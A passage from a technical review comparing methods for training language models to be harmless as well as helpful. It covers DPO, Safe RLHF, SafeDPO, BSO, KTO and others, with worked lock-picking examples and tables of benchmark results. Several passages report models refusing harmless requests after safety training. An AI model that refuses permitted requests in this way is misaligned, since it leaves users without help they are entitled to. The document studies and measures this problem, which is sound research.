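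DPO can also go wrong on the two responses in the pair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, published a proof in May 2026 that DPO and RLHF share an objective only under a condition: the optimal RLHF policy must give the response that people prefer the higher probability. Whether it does depends on the reference model, the rewards and β:

log [π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x)] = log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] + [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)] / β

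For R and H in the lock example, the reference model's log odds are −0.92 and the reward gap is 3. With a β of 1, the optimal policy's log odds are 2.08, so R is more likely than H. With a β of 10, they are −0.62, so H remains more likely. R is more likely only when β is below about 3.3.

The two halves of the proof assume different data. To show that DPO and RLHF agree when the condition holds, Yang and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so about 5% of the labels on R and H would favour H. With such labels, DPO stops at the same odds as RLHF, but it also does so with a β of 10, when the condition fails and both methods end with H more likely than R.

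To show that the methods disagree when the condition fails, the proof uses a pair on which every label favours R. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so DPO never settles on the policy that is optimal for the true rewards. This also happens when the condition holds, because it depends on whether the labels record how often people disagree, not on which response the optimal policy prefers. With one label per pair, DPO's loss is usually lowest at a wider gap than RLHF's ideal policy has, and a reward model fitted to the same labels also tends to overestimate gaps.

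The paper is right that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favours the worse response. Yang and colleagues estimate that their condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and a β of 0.1. That figure is hard to interpret because the reward scores behind it are probably not on the scale that the formula needs. The average gap between them is only 0.02, which would mean that people choose the better response 50.5% of the time. The reference model's log odds also vary enormously between pairs, probably in large part because longer responses have lower total probabilities.

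In a more informative experiment, they made deliberately bad reference models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses, then applied DPO to the remaining pairs. The DPO-trained models won 15% to 17% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Models trained with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), won 24% to 28%. CPO adds a margin to DPO's loss, so the policy has to widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses further before the updates become small.

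The main experiments do not include a safety benchmark. CPO would not prevent the failure in policy A, because that policy already meets CPO's requirement by making R three times as likely as S. A larger margin would only push the probabilities of the two refusals further apart.

### When every labelled response is harmful

Both HH and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many pairs in which neither response is safe. Suppose the reference model refuses the lock question 50% of the time, gives V (the vague instructions) 20% of the time and gives H 30% of the time. Labellers compare only V and H, and 88% prefer V, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.

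RLHF's reward model learns to score V 2 points higher than H, but it has to extrapolate to score refusals. If it has learned from other prompts to score refusals 1 point above V, the optimal policy at a β of 1 refuses 85% of the time. If it scores refusals halfway between V and H, the optimal policy refuses only 43% of the time, gives V 47% of the time and gives H 10% of the time. In this second case, full instructions become rarer, but harmful responses overall rise from 50% to 57%.

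DPO widens the gap between V and H but doesn't score refusals. If refusals stay at 50%, matching the labels moves V to 42% and H to 8%. The model's harmful advice becomes less dangerous but is just as frequent. Refusals could also rise or fall without changing the loss on this pair.

KTO makes V more likely if developers split the pairs, but makes both V and H less likely if labellers judged each response on its own. In the second case, refusals probably become more likely because they are the only alternative in this example, but a real model could instead produce another harmful answer or nonsense.

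RRHF has the worst outcome. It fine-tunes the policy on the top-ranked response, so its loss keeps falling until the policy always gives V and never refuses.

Ranking more harmful responses does not help. Let G be a third response that adds advice on avoiding cameras to the full instructions, and let everyone rank V first, H second and G last. Early in DPO training, H's win over G and its loss to V roughly cancel, so training raises the probability of V, lowers that of G and has little direct effect on that of H. When the same comparisons are split into single examples for KTO, H is labelled desirable once and undesirable once, with much the same effect. RRHF still trains the model to imitate V. More comparisons clarify the order among the harmful responses but still provide no evidence that a refusal would be better.

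### Which safeguards help

A KL penalty computed on fresh samples discourages the policy from drifting towards responses outside the data. In the table at the start of this section, policy B has a lower KL divergence than A, so the penalty leaves B with the higher score if the two are otherwise equal. But policy C, the safest of the three, has the highest divergence and so receives the largest penalty. DPO could use such a penalty too, but it would then need to sample responses during training.

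An SFT term on the preferred response works well when that response is safe. For R, the term is 1.90 under policy A and 0.33 under policy C, so the combined loss now favours C. When the preferred response is V, the same term trains the model to give vague lock-picking instructions, just as RRHF does. Developers should check that preferred responses are safe before adding the term.

Safety labels make that check possible, and they let DPO users discard pairs in which both responses are harmful. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, discarding these pairs raised a DPO model's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%. But this doesn't remove pairs of two refusals, which made up most of the data in Razin and colleagues' experiment. A CHES filter removes both kinds of pair, and can also remove pairs of a safe and an unsafe response that the model represents in similar ways. Its main drawback is that it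 removed at least 85% of the data in the settings that worked.

Developers can easily track the probability of preferred responses during training, but it is an unreliable warning sign. In *Suan*, it fell while the model became safer, and it can also rise while a model becomes more dangerous. If DPO moved the lock policy to 0.25 for R, 0.05 for S and 0.70 for H, there would be no likelihood displacement because the preferred response would be more likely than before, but the instructions would also be more likely. To find out whether harm has become less likely, developers have to sample the trained policy's responses to red-team prompts and judge them.

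## Helpfulness and harmlessness as one preference or two

A model that refuses every request would pass any test that counts only harmful responses, so developers also have to train for helpfulness. They can ask labellers for one overall judgment of each pair of responses, or for separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In principle, a single ordering can reflect both, because a reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt. It can rank detailed instructions first when a user asks how to bake bread and last when a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock. The harder part is collecting labels that express such an ordering and training a model to learn it.

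### Reward models trained on one value

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons from HH and varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which response crowdworkers had found less harmful. Those trained only on harmlessness data did equally badly at predicting which response crowdworkers had found more helpful.

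Random guessing would be right about half the time, so these models had learned something that usually gave the wrong answer. On a red-team prompt, the more harmful response is often the one that does what the user asked, so a helpfulness model will tend to score H (the lock-picking instructions) above R (the refusal with reasons). Conversely, a model that has learned to favour refusals may also favour them for harmless requests, such as a request for a bread recipe.

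Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned to predict both kinds of choice, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. They suggest that a reward model trained on both may first classify the prompt and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models do this more reliably. The conflict seems fairly specific to these two values, since adding comparisons of summaries to the HH data did not make large reward models less accurate on either task.

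The policies fit this pattern. Those trained on both kinds of data were very helpful, and much less harmful than those trained only for helpfulness, so one learned reward can capture both values well enough to be useful. But HH is a fairly easy test of this, because each crowdworker judged one quality at a time, on prompts chosen for that quality. They didn't have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, as they would for a lock-picking question from someone who might be locked out of their own home.

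In BeaverTails, labellers judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of the same answers. Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label. Harmful answers are thus not more helpful in general, but because this correlation pools all prompts, the two qualities could still conflict on some of them.

### Four ways to combine the values

Suppose that separate comparisons give the lock responses these scores, where a positive cost means that a response is harmful:

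| Response | Helpfulness reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R (refusal with reasons) | 1 | −2 |
| S (curt refusal) | 0 | −2 |
| H (full instructions) | 2 | 3 |

Developers can combine the two values in four main ways:

- They can mix the pairs and train one reward model, as Bai and colleagues did. The proportions of data and prompts then set the balance.
- They can train two reward models and switch between them, using the harmlessness score only when a prompt or response looks dangerous. Or they can add the scores, with a fixed weight ν on the cost: reward − ν × cost.
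- They can maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm.
- They can put safety strictly first, so that helpfulness only decides between responses that are equally safe.

With a fixed weight, R outscores H whenever ν is above 0.2, but a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh the harm. At a ν of 0.5, H would outscore R if its helpfulness rose above 3.5. A strict order rules this out. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites Meta's Llama 2 as a case in which developers had to adjust such weights by hand. The GPT-5 reward is a later variation that multiplies the two scores.

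### Safe RLHF step by step

Safe RLHF sets a limit on expected harm. It uses the labelling scheme from BeaverTails, in which each response gets a safety label and each pair of responses is compared twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way.

A separate cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. Let y_h be the more harmful response in a pair, y_l the less harmful one, and s a label that is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The loss is:

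cost loss = −log σ(c(y_h) − c(y_l)) − log σ(s_h × c(y_h)) − log σ(s_l × c(y_l))

The first term puts the two responses in order, and the other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. For example, H and V (the vague lock-picking instructions) are both harmful. Costs of 3 for H and 1 for V give a loss of 0.49. Costs of 1 and −1 keep the same gap but raise the loss to 1.75, because V's cost is now on the safe side of zero. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and harmful. Each safety label then becomes a comparison with that response, and the whole loss fits the Bradley-Terry model.

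The comparisons matter as well as the labels. Harmlessness improved much less when the cost came from the output of an ordinary safety classifier, probably because training a classifier does little to make it distinguish between degrees of harm.

Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

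maximise the average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The setting d makes the limit stricter when it is positive. To enforce the limit, the training program multiplies the excess cost by a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward:

objective = average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

Training alternates between updating the policy with PPO and updating λ from a running average of recent costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that handle images as well as text, writes out the update:

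log λ_new = log λ + α × λ × (average cost + d)

Here α is a learning rate. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, an average cost 2 above the limit raises λ to 1.22, and an average cost 2 below it lowers λ to 0.82. The penalty therefore grows while the policy is too harmful and shrinks once it is safe enough, so training then puts more weight on helpfulness.

Safe RLHF also keeps the KL penalty. For a β of 1 and a reference model that gives R, S and H probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the best policy for each λ is:

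| λ | R | S | H | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 2.07 |
| 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −1.63 |

Training for helpfulness without a cost limit raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.81. If d is zero, λ settles at about 0.38, where the average cost equals the limit.

### Results after three rounds

Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF three times, starting with Alpaca-7B. In each round they collected new responses and labels, then trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked.

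Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also preferred the final model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its Elo rating, which converts wins in paired comparisons into points, rose by 364 for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual scale, it would therefore win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. When GPT-4 judged instead, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

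The original model complied with many harmful requests, so it had a lot of room to improve. The test set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. None of these figures measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. This is evidence that an adjustable multiplier works better in practice. But in theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same best policy, as 0.38 does in the lock example. Safe RLHF may have done better because changing the weight during training works better, or because none of the seven weights was close to the right one.

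### Rare harm under an average limit

At the limit in the lock example, the policy still gives the instructions 40% of the time. Each set of instructions has a cost of 3 and each refusal a cost of −2, so at that rate the costs cancel out. Raising d to 1 lowers the permitted share to 20%.

The average also covers all prompts. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is zero, even if that one gives bomb-making instructions. Extra caution on already safe prompts can therefore offset severe harm on others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and proposes counting negative costs as zero. The average can then be zero only if no response is harmful. In the lock example, no finite λ achieves that, so λ would keep rising as long as H appeared in the samples. The paper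 reports that its method made models safer than Safe RLHF did.

Other researchers have changed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a test that guarantees this at a chosen confidence level. But the guarantee still concerns the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead limits the whole distribution of costs, so that the trained policy may not exceed any given cost more often than a reference policy does. On prompts unlike those in training, versions that put extra weight on the costliest responses won more harmlessness comparisons against Safe RLHF than they lost. This limit gives little protection if the reference policy itself often produces severe harm.

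All these limits apply to scores from a cost model, which is sometimes wrong. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of test responses as safe or harmful. If it scores a harmful response below zero, the response counts as safe under any of these rules.

### Adding safety to DPO

Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a multiplier to RLHF, which is already complicated. Several researchers have tried to get the same result with DPO.

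Constrained DPO keeps the multiplier but replaces PPO with DPO. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, first train a reward model and a cost model. For a given λ, they score every response in the dataset as reward − λ × cost, draw new preference labels from those scores and run DPO on them. They then estimate the trained policy's average cost, adjust λ and repeat. In the lock example, H would be preferred in 73% of the new labels for R and H when λ is 0. R would be preferred in 73% when λ is 0.4 and in 98% when λ is 1.

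The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B, with five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts. Learned models scored the responses, and the figures after ± show how widely the costs varied.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
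| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

Ordinary DPO made the model more helpful and more harmful. Constrained DPO achieved a higher reward than Safe RLHF, though the Safe RLHF model started from the older Alpaca-7B. Liu and colleagues consider a λ of 0.4 the best setting because it gives the highest reward while keeping the average cost within a limit of zero. But a limit on the average guarantees little about individual responses. If the costs roughly follow a bell curve, nearly half of that model's responses are on the harmful side of zero.

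SACPO splits the work into two stages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, describe it as aligning a model for helpfulness and then realigning the result for safety. The formula for the best policy explains why this can work, because the combined factor splits into two:

exp((r − λc) / β) = exp(r / β) × exp(−λc / β)

A first DPO run on helpfulness pairs can supply the first factor. A second run on safety pairs can supply the other, with the helpful model as its reference and β/λ in place of β. In the lock example, the first run would take the policy to the row for λ = 0, with H at 81%, and the second could take it to the row for λ = 0.8. Real training rarely reaches these ideal policies, so ending the second run too early could leave the model more harmful than it was before the first.

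### One pair through SafeDPO

SafeDPO puts safety strictly first. It needs pairs ranked by helpfulness and a safety label for each response, but no reward or cost model. It treats each pair according to its labels:

- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them.
- If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.
- If both are safe, it keeps the helpfulness order.

It then adds a margin Δ to the DPO loss. With r̂ for the implicit reward and u equal to 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the loss is:

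loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − Δ × (u_l − u_w))

Suppose a labeller finds H more helpful than R. Ordinary DPO on this pair would make the lock-picking instructions more likely. SafeDPO makes R the preferred response, and since H is unsafe, the margin applies. With a β of 1 and a Δ of 2, the loss and the gradient weight change as follows:

| Policy (R, S, H) | Loss without margin | Weight without margin | Loss with margin | Weight with margin |
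|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (start) | 0.693 | 0.5 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.780 | 0.542 |
| 0.8, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.138 | 0.129 |

The swap reverses the direction of training, and the margin keeps training going longer. At the second policy, the weight is nearly four times as large with the margin as without it.

R and S are both safe, so the margin is zero and SafeDPO trains the model to prefer the more helpful one. It discards the pair V and H, which avoids training the model to give vague lock-picking instructions, but also means the model can't learn from the difference in how harmful they are.

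SafeDPO relies heavily on the safety labels. If a labeller marks H as safe by mistake, SafeDPO keeps it as the preferred response and trains the model to give it. The opposite mistake encourages over-refusal. If a labeller marks a good answer about medication as unsafe and the other response is a refusal, SafeDPO prefers the refusal and trains the model towards it with the full margin.

### BSO: where the margin comes from

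SafeDPO's designers introduced the margin as a practical improvement. Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, derive it from a reward that subtracts a fixed penalty C from every unsafe response:

safe reward = r(x, y) − C × u(y)

For two responses a and b, the best policy for this reward satisfies:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × [P(a preferred) / P(b preferred)]^(1/β) × exp(−C × (u_a − u_b) / β)

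With a β of 1 and a C of 2, H is 2.5 × 2.72 × 0.135 = 0.92 times as likely as R. The three factors come from the reference model, the helpfulness preferences and the safety labels, respectively. With the same β and a C of 10, H is about 0.0003 times as likely as R.

BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization) trains the policy to match this ratio. It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance defined by a convex function h:

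B(a ‖ b) = h(a) − h(b) − h′(b) × (a − b)

This divergence is zero only when a equals b. Developers don't know the true helpfulness probabilities, but they can compute the divergence, up to a constant, as an average over labelled pairs. Each choice of h gives a different loss. The logistic choice gives SafeDPO's loss with C in place of Δ, so the margin is the penalty for an unsafe response.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, given the original helpfulness labels, enough data and a flexible enough model, each of these losses leads to the best policy for the safe reward. In practice a large C makes training unstable, so they use a moderate C and swap or discard pairs as SafeDPO does. After the swap, the safe response is labelled as preferred in every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, so the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two becomes. The proof therefore does not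 describe where the practical version stops widening that gap.

Their preferred h gives more weight to pairs in which a safe response beats an unsafe one. SafeDPO's weight can never exceed 1, twice the starting weight of a pair of safe responses, while BSO's weight has no upper limit. Applied literally with the best settings for the smaller model (a C of 30 and an amplification of 0.2), the formula gives a pair with one safe and one unsafe response about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the starting weight of a pair of safe ones. The training program presumably limits such updates.

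The researchers trained Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO all made the models safer but somewhat less helpful, while BSO did better than all three on both safety and helpfulness. On the smaller model, a small C did little for safety, and a C of 40 or more reduced both safety and helpfulness. Amplification of 0.6 or more made both collapse. The main results use scores from public reward and cost models, so they do not show whether people would find the responses safer, or how often the models refuse harmless requests.

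### What KTO and RRHF would need

KTO can already use safety labels, but it allows only one yes-or-no judgment per response. To put safety first, developers could label every unsafe response undesirable and label the safe ones by helpfulness. If they labelled S desirable, KTO would not train the model to prefer R to S. If they labelled S undesirable, KTO would treat it like H unless H had a larger weight. Developers could imitate Safe RLHF by sampling responses during training and raising the weight on unsafe examples whenever too many samples are harmful.

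RRHF would need a ranking that puts every safe response above every unsafe one and orders the responses within each group by helpfulness. For the lock question, that order is R, S, H. Adding up scores, as Wombat's developers did, can put H first instead. Developers would also have to switch off the fine-tuning term when all the candidates are unsafe, and add a margin to the ranking loss so that it keeps pushing unsafe responses down after the order is right.

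Some research comes close to giving KTO or RRHF separate helpfulness and safety objectives. *Safe at the Margins* applied KTO to safe and unsafe examples, and *GuardPaint* gave unsafe examples extra weight. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) applies a ranking loss with a margin, similar to the one in SLiC-HF, to pairs of safe and unsafe responses. But the direct methods with separate objectives that Nguyen and colleagues review are all based on DPO, and it is unclear whether anyone has built full equivalents for KTO or RRHF.

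### Separate labels or one overall judgment

Dai and colleagues compared separate labels for helpfulness and safety with a single overall preference, using the responses from their first round. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on overall preference. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. A model trained with ordinary PPO on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

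Ji and colleagues ran a similar comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has both kinds of label. They trained three versions of Alpaca, using ordinary RLHF for the overall labels and Safe RLHF for the separate ones. The table shows how often each trained model beat its own starting model.

| Starting model | Overall label: helpfulness (%) | Overall label: harmlessness (%) | Separate labels: helpfulness (%) | Separate labels: harmlessness (%) |
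|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 92.5 |

Separate labels did better in every case, but both experiments also changed the training method, so the cost model and the multiplier may explain some of the improvement. Data quality also mattered. Models trained on separate labels from the older BeaverTails dataset did worse on both measures than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's overall labels. With Alpaca 2, the harmlessness win rate was 63.8% for BeaverTails and 88.6% for the overall labels.

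Separate labels also let developers change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without collecting new judgments. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes this trade-off during text generation instead of training, applying the reward and cost without changing the model.

The main argument for an overall judgment is that somebody eventually has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. With separate labels, the developer weighs them using a single number, such as d, Δ or C, that applies to every prompt. A labeller making an overall judgment can weigh them case by case, and decide, for example, that a general explanation of how locks work is worth a small risk. Labellers asked only about harm also have no reason to prefer a useful answer to a refusal, which contributed to the early policies that recommended therapy to anyone who seemed unhappy.

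The evidence on over-refusal does not clearly favour either approach. In *Suan*, DPO and SafeDPO both made models very safe but increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality, so SafeDPO's safety labels did not prevent these problems. The Suan method largely avoided them without safety labels, so changing the loss can reduce over-refusal even when the labels stay the same. The strength of the training also matters. In tests on Llama 3.1, raising β kept Suan models close to the reference model, but changing β did not reliably do this for DPO or SafeDPO.

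None of these experiments changes only the labels and then measures refusals of harmless requests. PKU-SafeRLHF would allow this test, because annotators gave both an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same responses. Researchers could train one reward model on the overall labels and another on a fixed combination of the separate ones, then use the same PPO settings for both.

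## Which method produces the more harmless model

No method consistently produced the most harmless model across experiments. DPO was safer than KTO on one model and less safe on two others, while PPO did very well in some studies and badly in another. Changing the training data often made a bigger difference than changing the method.

### PPO, DPO and KTO on the same training data

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT. The main results first appeared in a 2025 preprint by the same group with the same title, so the two papers are one study. The 2026 version adds a second model, Qwen2.

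Every method started from the same version of LLaMA-7B, which had been trained to follow ordinary instructions but had no safety training. Each method also used the same data, which consisted of about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, with one safe and one unsafe response in each pair. A larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, then judged whether each answer to a dangerous prompt was harmful by comparing it with a safe reference answer.

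The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on prompts from three datasets, of which only PKU-SafeRLHF appeared in training. "Best of 16" means that PPO's reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, with no further training.

| Model | Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | Best of 16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
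| LLaMA-7B | PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2 | DPO | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2 | KTO | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2 | ORPO | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |

On LLaMA-7B, DPO and PPO were the safest overall. KTO did slightly better than PPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts but gave harmful answers to a third of the DataAdvisor prompts. The PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were probably the mildest, because the researchers kept only prompts that had two safe responses in the dataset.

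On Qwen2, KTO gave less than half as many harmful answers as DPO on all three sets. The order of DPO and KTO therefore differs between the two models, although Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs between methods as consistent across them. They did not test PPO on Qwen2. They report that before preference training, Qwen2 gave 0.4% harmful answers on BeaverTails and 83.4% on DataAdvisor. These figures seem to contain a misprint, so it is hard to tell how much each method improved the model.

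The settings may have put KTO at a disadvantage. KTO's designers recommend learning rates 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's, but Janiak and colleagues used the same rate for both. They also gave KTO a β of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for DPO, which makes KTO's value curve flatten sooner. However, the paper lists only one set of settings. If the researchers also used it for Qwen2, it can't explain why KTO won there.

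Training with DPO also produced more useful refusals. The judge checked whether a refusal explained the consequences of the harmful act or offered guidance, and how it compared with the reference answer. On DataAdvisor, the LLaMA-7B model matched or beat the reference 74.7% of the time after DPO, 32.8% after PPO and 23.5% after KTO. In the lock example, DPO would have produced more refusals like R, which gives reasons and an alternative, while PPO would have produced more like the curt S.

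That extra guidance came with longer answers to ordinary instructions. DPO's answers were at least as concise as the reference 43.1% of the time and KTO's 40.1%, compared with 62.1% for PPO. KTO and DPO did better on factual accuracy, matching or beating the reference on about 67% and 66% of AlpacaEval prompts, against 59% for PPO. The methods barely differed on a combined measure of how varied their responses were. People agreed with the judge on 98.4% of the harmful-answer verdicts they checked but only 63.2% of the conciseness verdicts, so the safety figures are more reliable than the conciseness figures.

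### DPO against KTO: loss or data

In *Safe at the Margins*, the 2025 Singlish study, KTO looks far better than DPO. The researchers trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for South-East Asian languages, on prompts built from Singaporean forum posts. For each unsafe prompt, they paired SEA-Lion's own answer with a refusal written by GPT-4o. For safe prompts, they kept only SEA-Lion's answer, so those examples were unpaired. Automatic classifiers then checked the trained models' responses to 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts.

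| Training | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts (%) | Refusals of unsafe prompts (%) | Refusals of safe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on DPO's data only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

After SFT, the model trained with DPO refused 24.0% of safe prompts, while the one trained with KTO refused 1.0%. But the KTO model had also trained on answers to safe prompts, which DPO could not use because they were not paired with alternative responses. When trained only on DPO's data, the KTO model refused 30.6% of safe prompts. The loss function therefore does not explain KTO's advantage. Every preferred response in DPO's data was a refusal, so nothing discouraged the model from refusing everything.

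KTO's ability to use unpaired answers is still a practical advantage. Giving DPO the same information would require a worse response to each safe prompt, such as a needless refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* used its own model to write such refusals.

SFT accounted for most of the improvement in safety. It cut toxic responses from 50.5% to 9.8%, and KTO then lowered them only to 8.7%. The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the figures in the table imply 83%. The researchers also tried KTO-S, a variant that reverses the sign of the reference point for responses that have become more likely since training began. KTO-S made training steadier, but the model trained with it after SFT refused 4.1% of safe prompts, four times as many as the model trained with ordinary KTO.

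KTO can also beat DPO when both learn from the same pairs. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on about 12,300 cybercrime pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested them on cybercrime and violence. The safety score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

Karouzos and colleagues applied each method directly to OLMo-3-7B, a model that had only learned to predict text. KTO reached a safety score of 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, while DPO reached 55.2% and 58.1%. The original model had scored 35.9% and 48.2%. The researchers suggest that KTO benefited from treating each response separately. But they made KTO's labels by splitting DPO's preference pairs, so the labels contained no more information than the pairs, and some responses labeled "desirable"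 may have been harmful. They also used a learning rate about 12 times as high for DPO as for KTO, so it is hard to tell whether the difference in scores came from the loss function.

Better data had a much larger effect. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer the violence prompts responsibly and treated its answers as preferred to the original ones. It was told to decline to help with harm and to suggest safe alternatives where possible. SFT on these answers raised OLMo's scores to 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, even though the new data contained no cybercrime prompts.

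Adding DPO on the same data lowered those scores to 74.5% and 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept both above 95%. The drop resembles likelihood displacement, but the researchers did not track the probabilities of the preferred responses. DPO's high learning rate may also have contributed. With the same settings on Llama-3.1-8B, DPO stayed above 95% on both kinds of prompt.

### The starting model and the choice of pairs

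In 2024, Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap between PPO and DPO than Janiak and colleagues later did. They started with Llama 2 7B, applied SFT on the general instructions in Alpaca, and then trained it on Dai and colleagues' SafeRLHF data. They treated the more helpful response in a pair as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They scored the results with Dai and colleagues' public reward and cost models. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model that Dai and colleagues also released.

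| Training | Safety rate (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| PPO | 99.5 | 1.69 |
| SFT on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6 | 4.47 |

DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4% when it started from the Alpaca model. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO added 16.4 points, probably because the Alpaca model rarely wrote responses like those in the dataset. DPO alone can leave such responses rare. PPO hardly needed the extra fine-tuning for safety, although the fine-tuning did make the model more helpful.

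Xu and colleagues raised DPO's safety rate by another 24 points, to within four points of PPO's, by keeping only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Janiak and colleagues trained only on such pairs, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. But the model had learned which safe answers were more useful from the pairs of two safe responses, and removing them lowered its helpfulness by more than five points on the reward model's scale.

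A smaller experiment also suggests that DPO works better after SFT. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, on HH. The table shows how many of its responses counted as harmless or helpful.

| Training | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 22 |
| SFT | 48 | 56 |
| DPO | 36 | 46 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44 | 66 |

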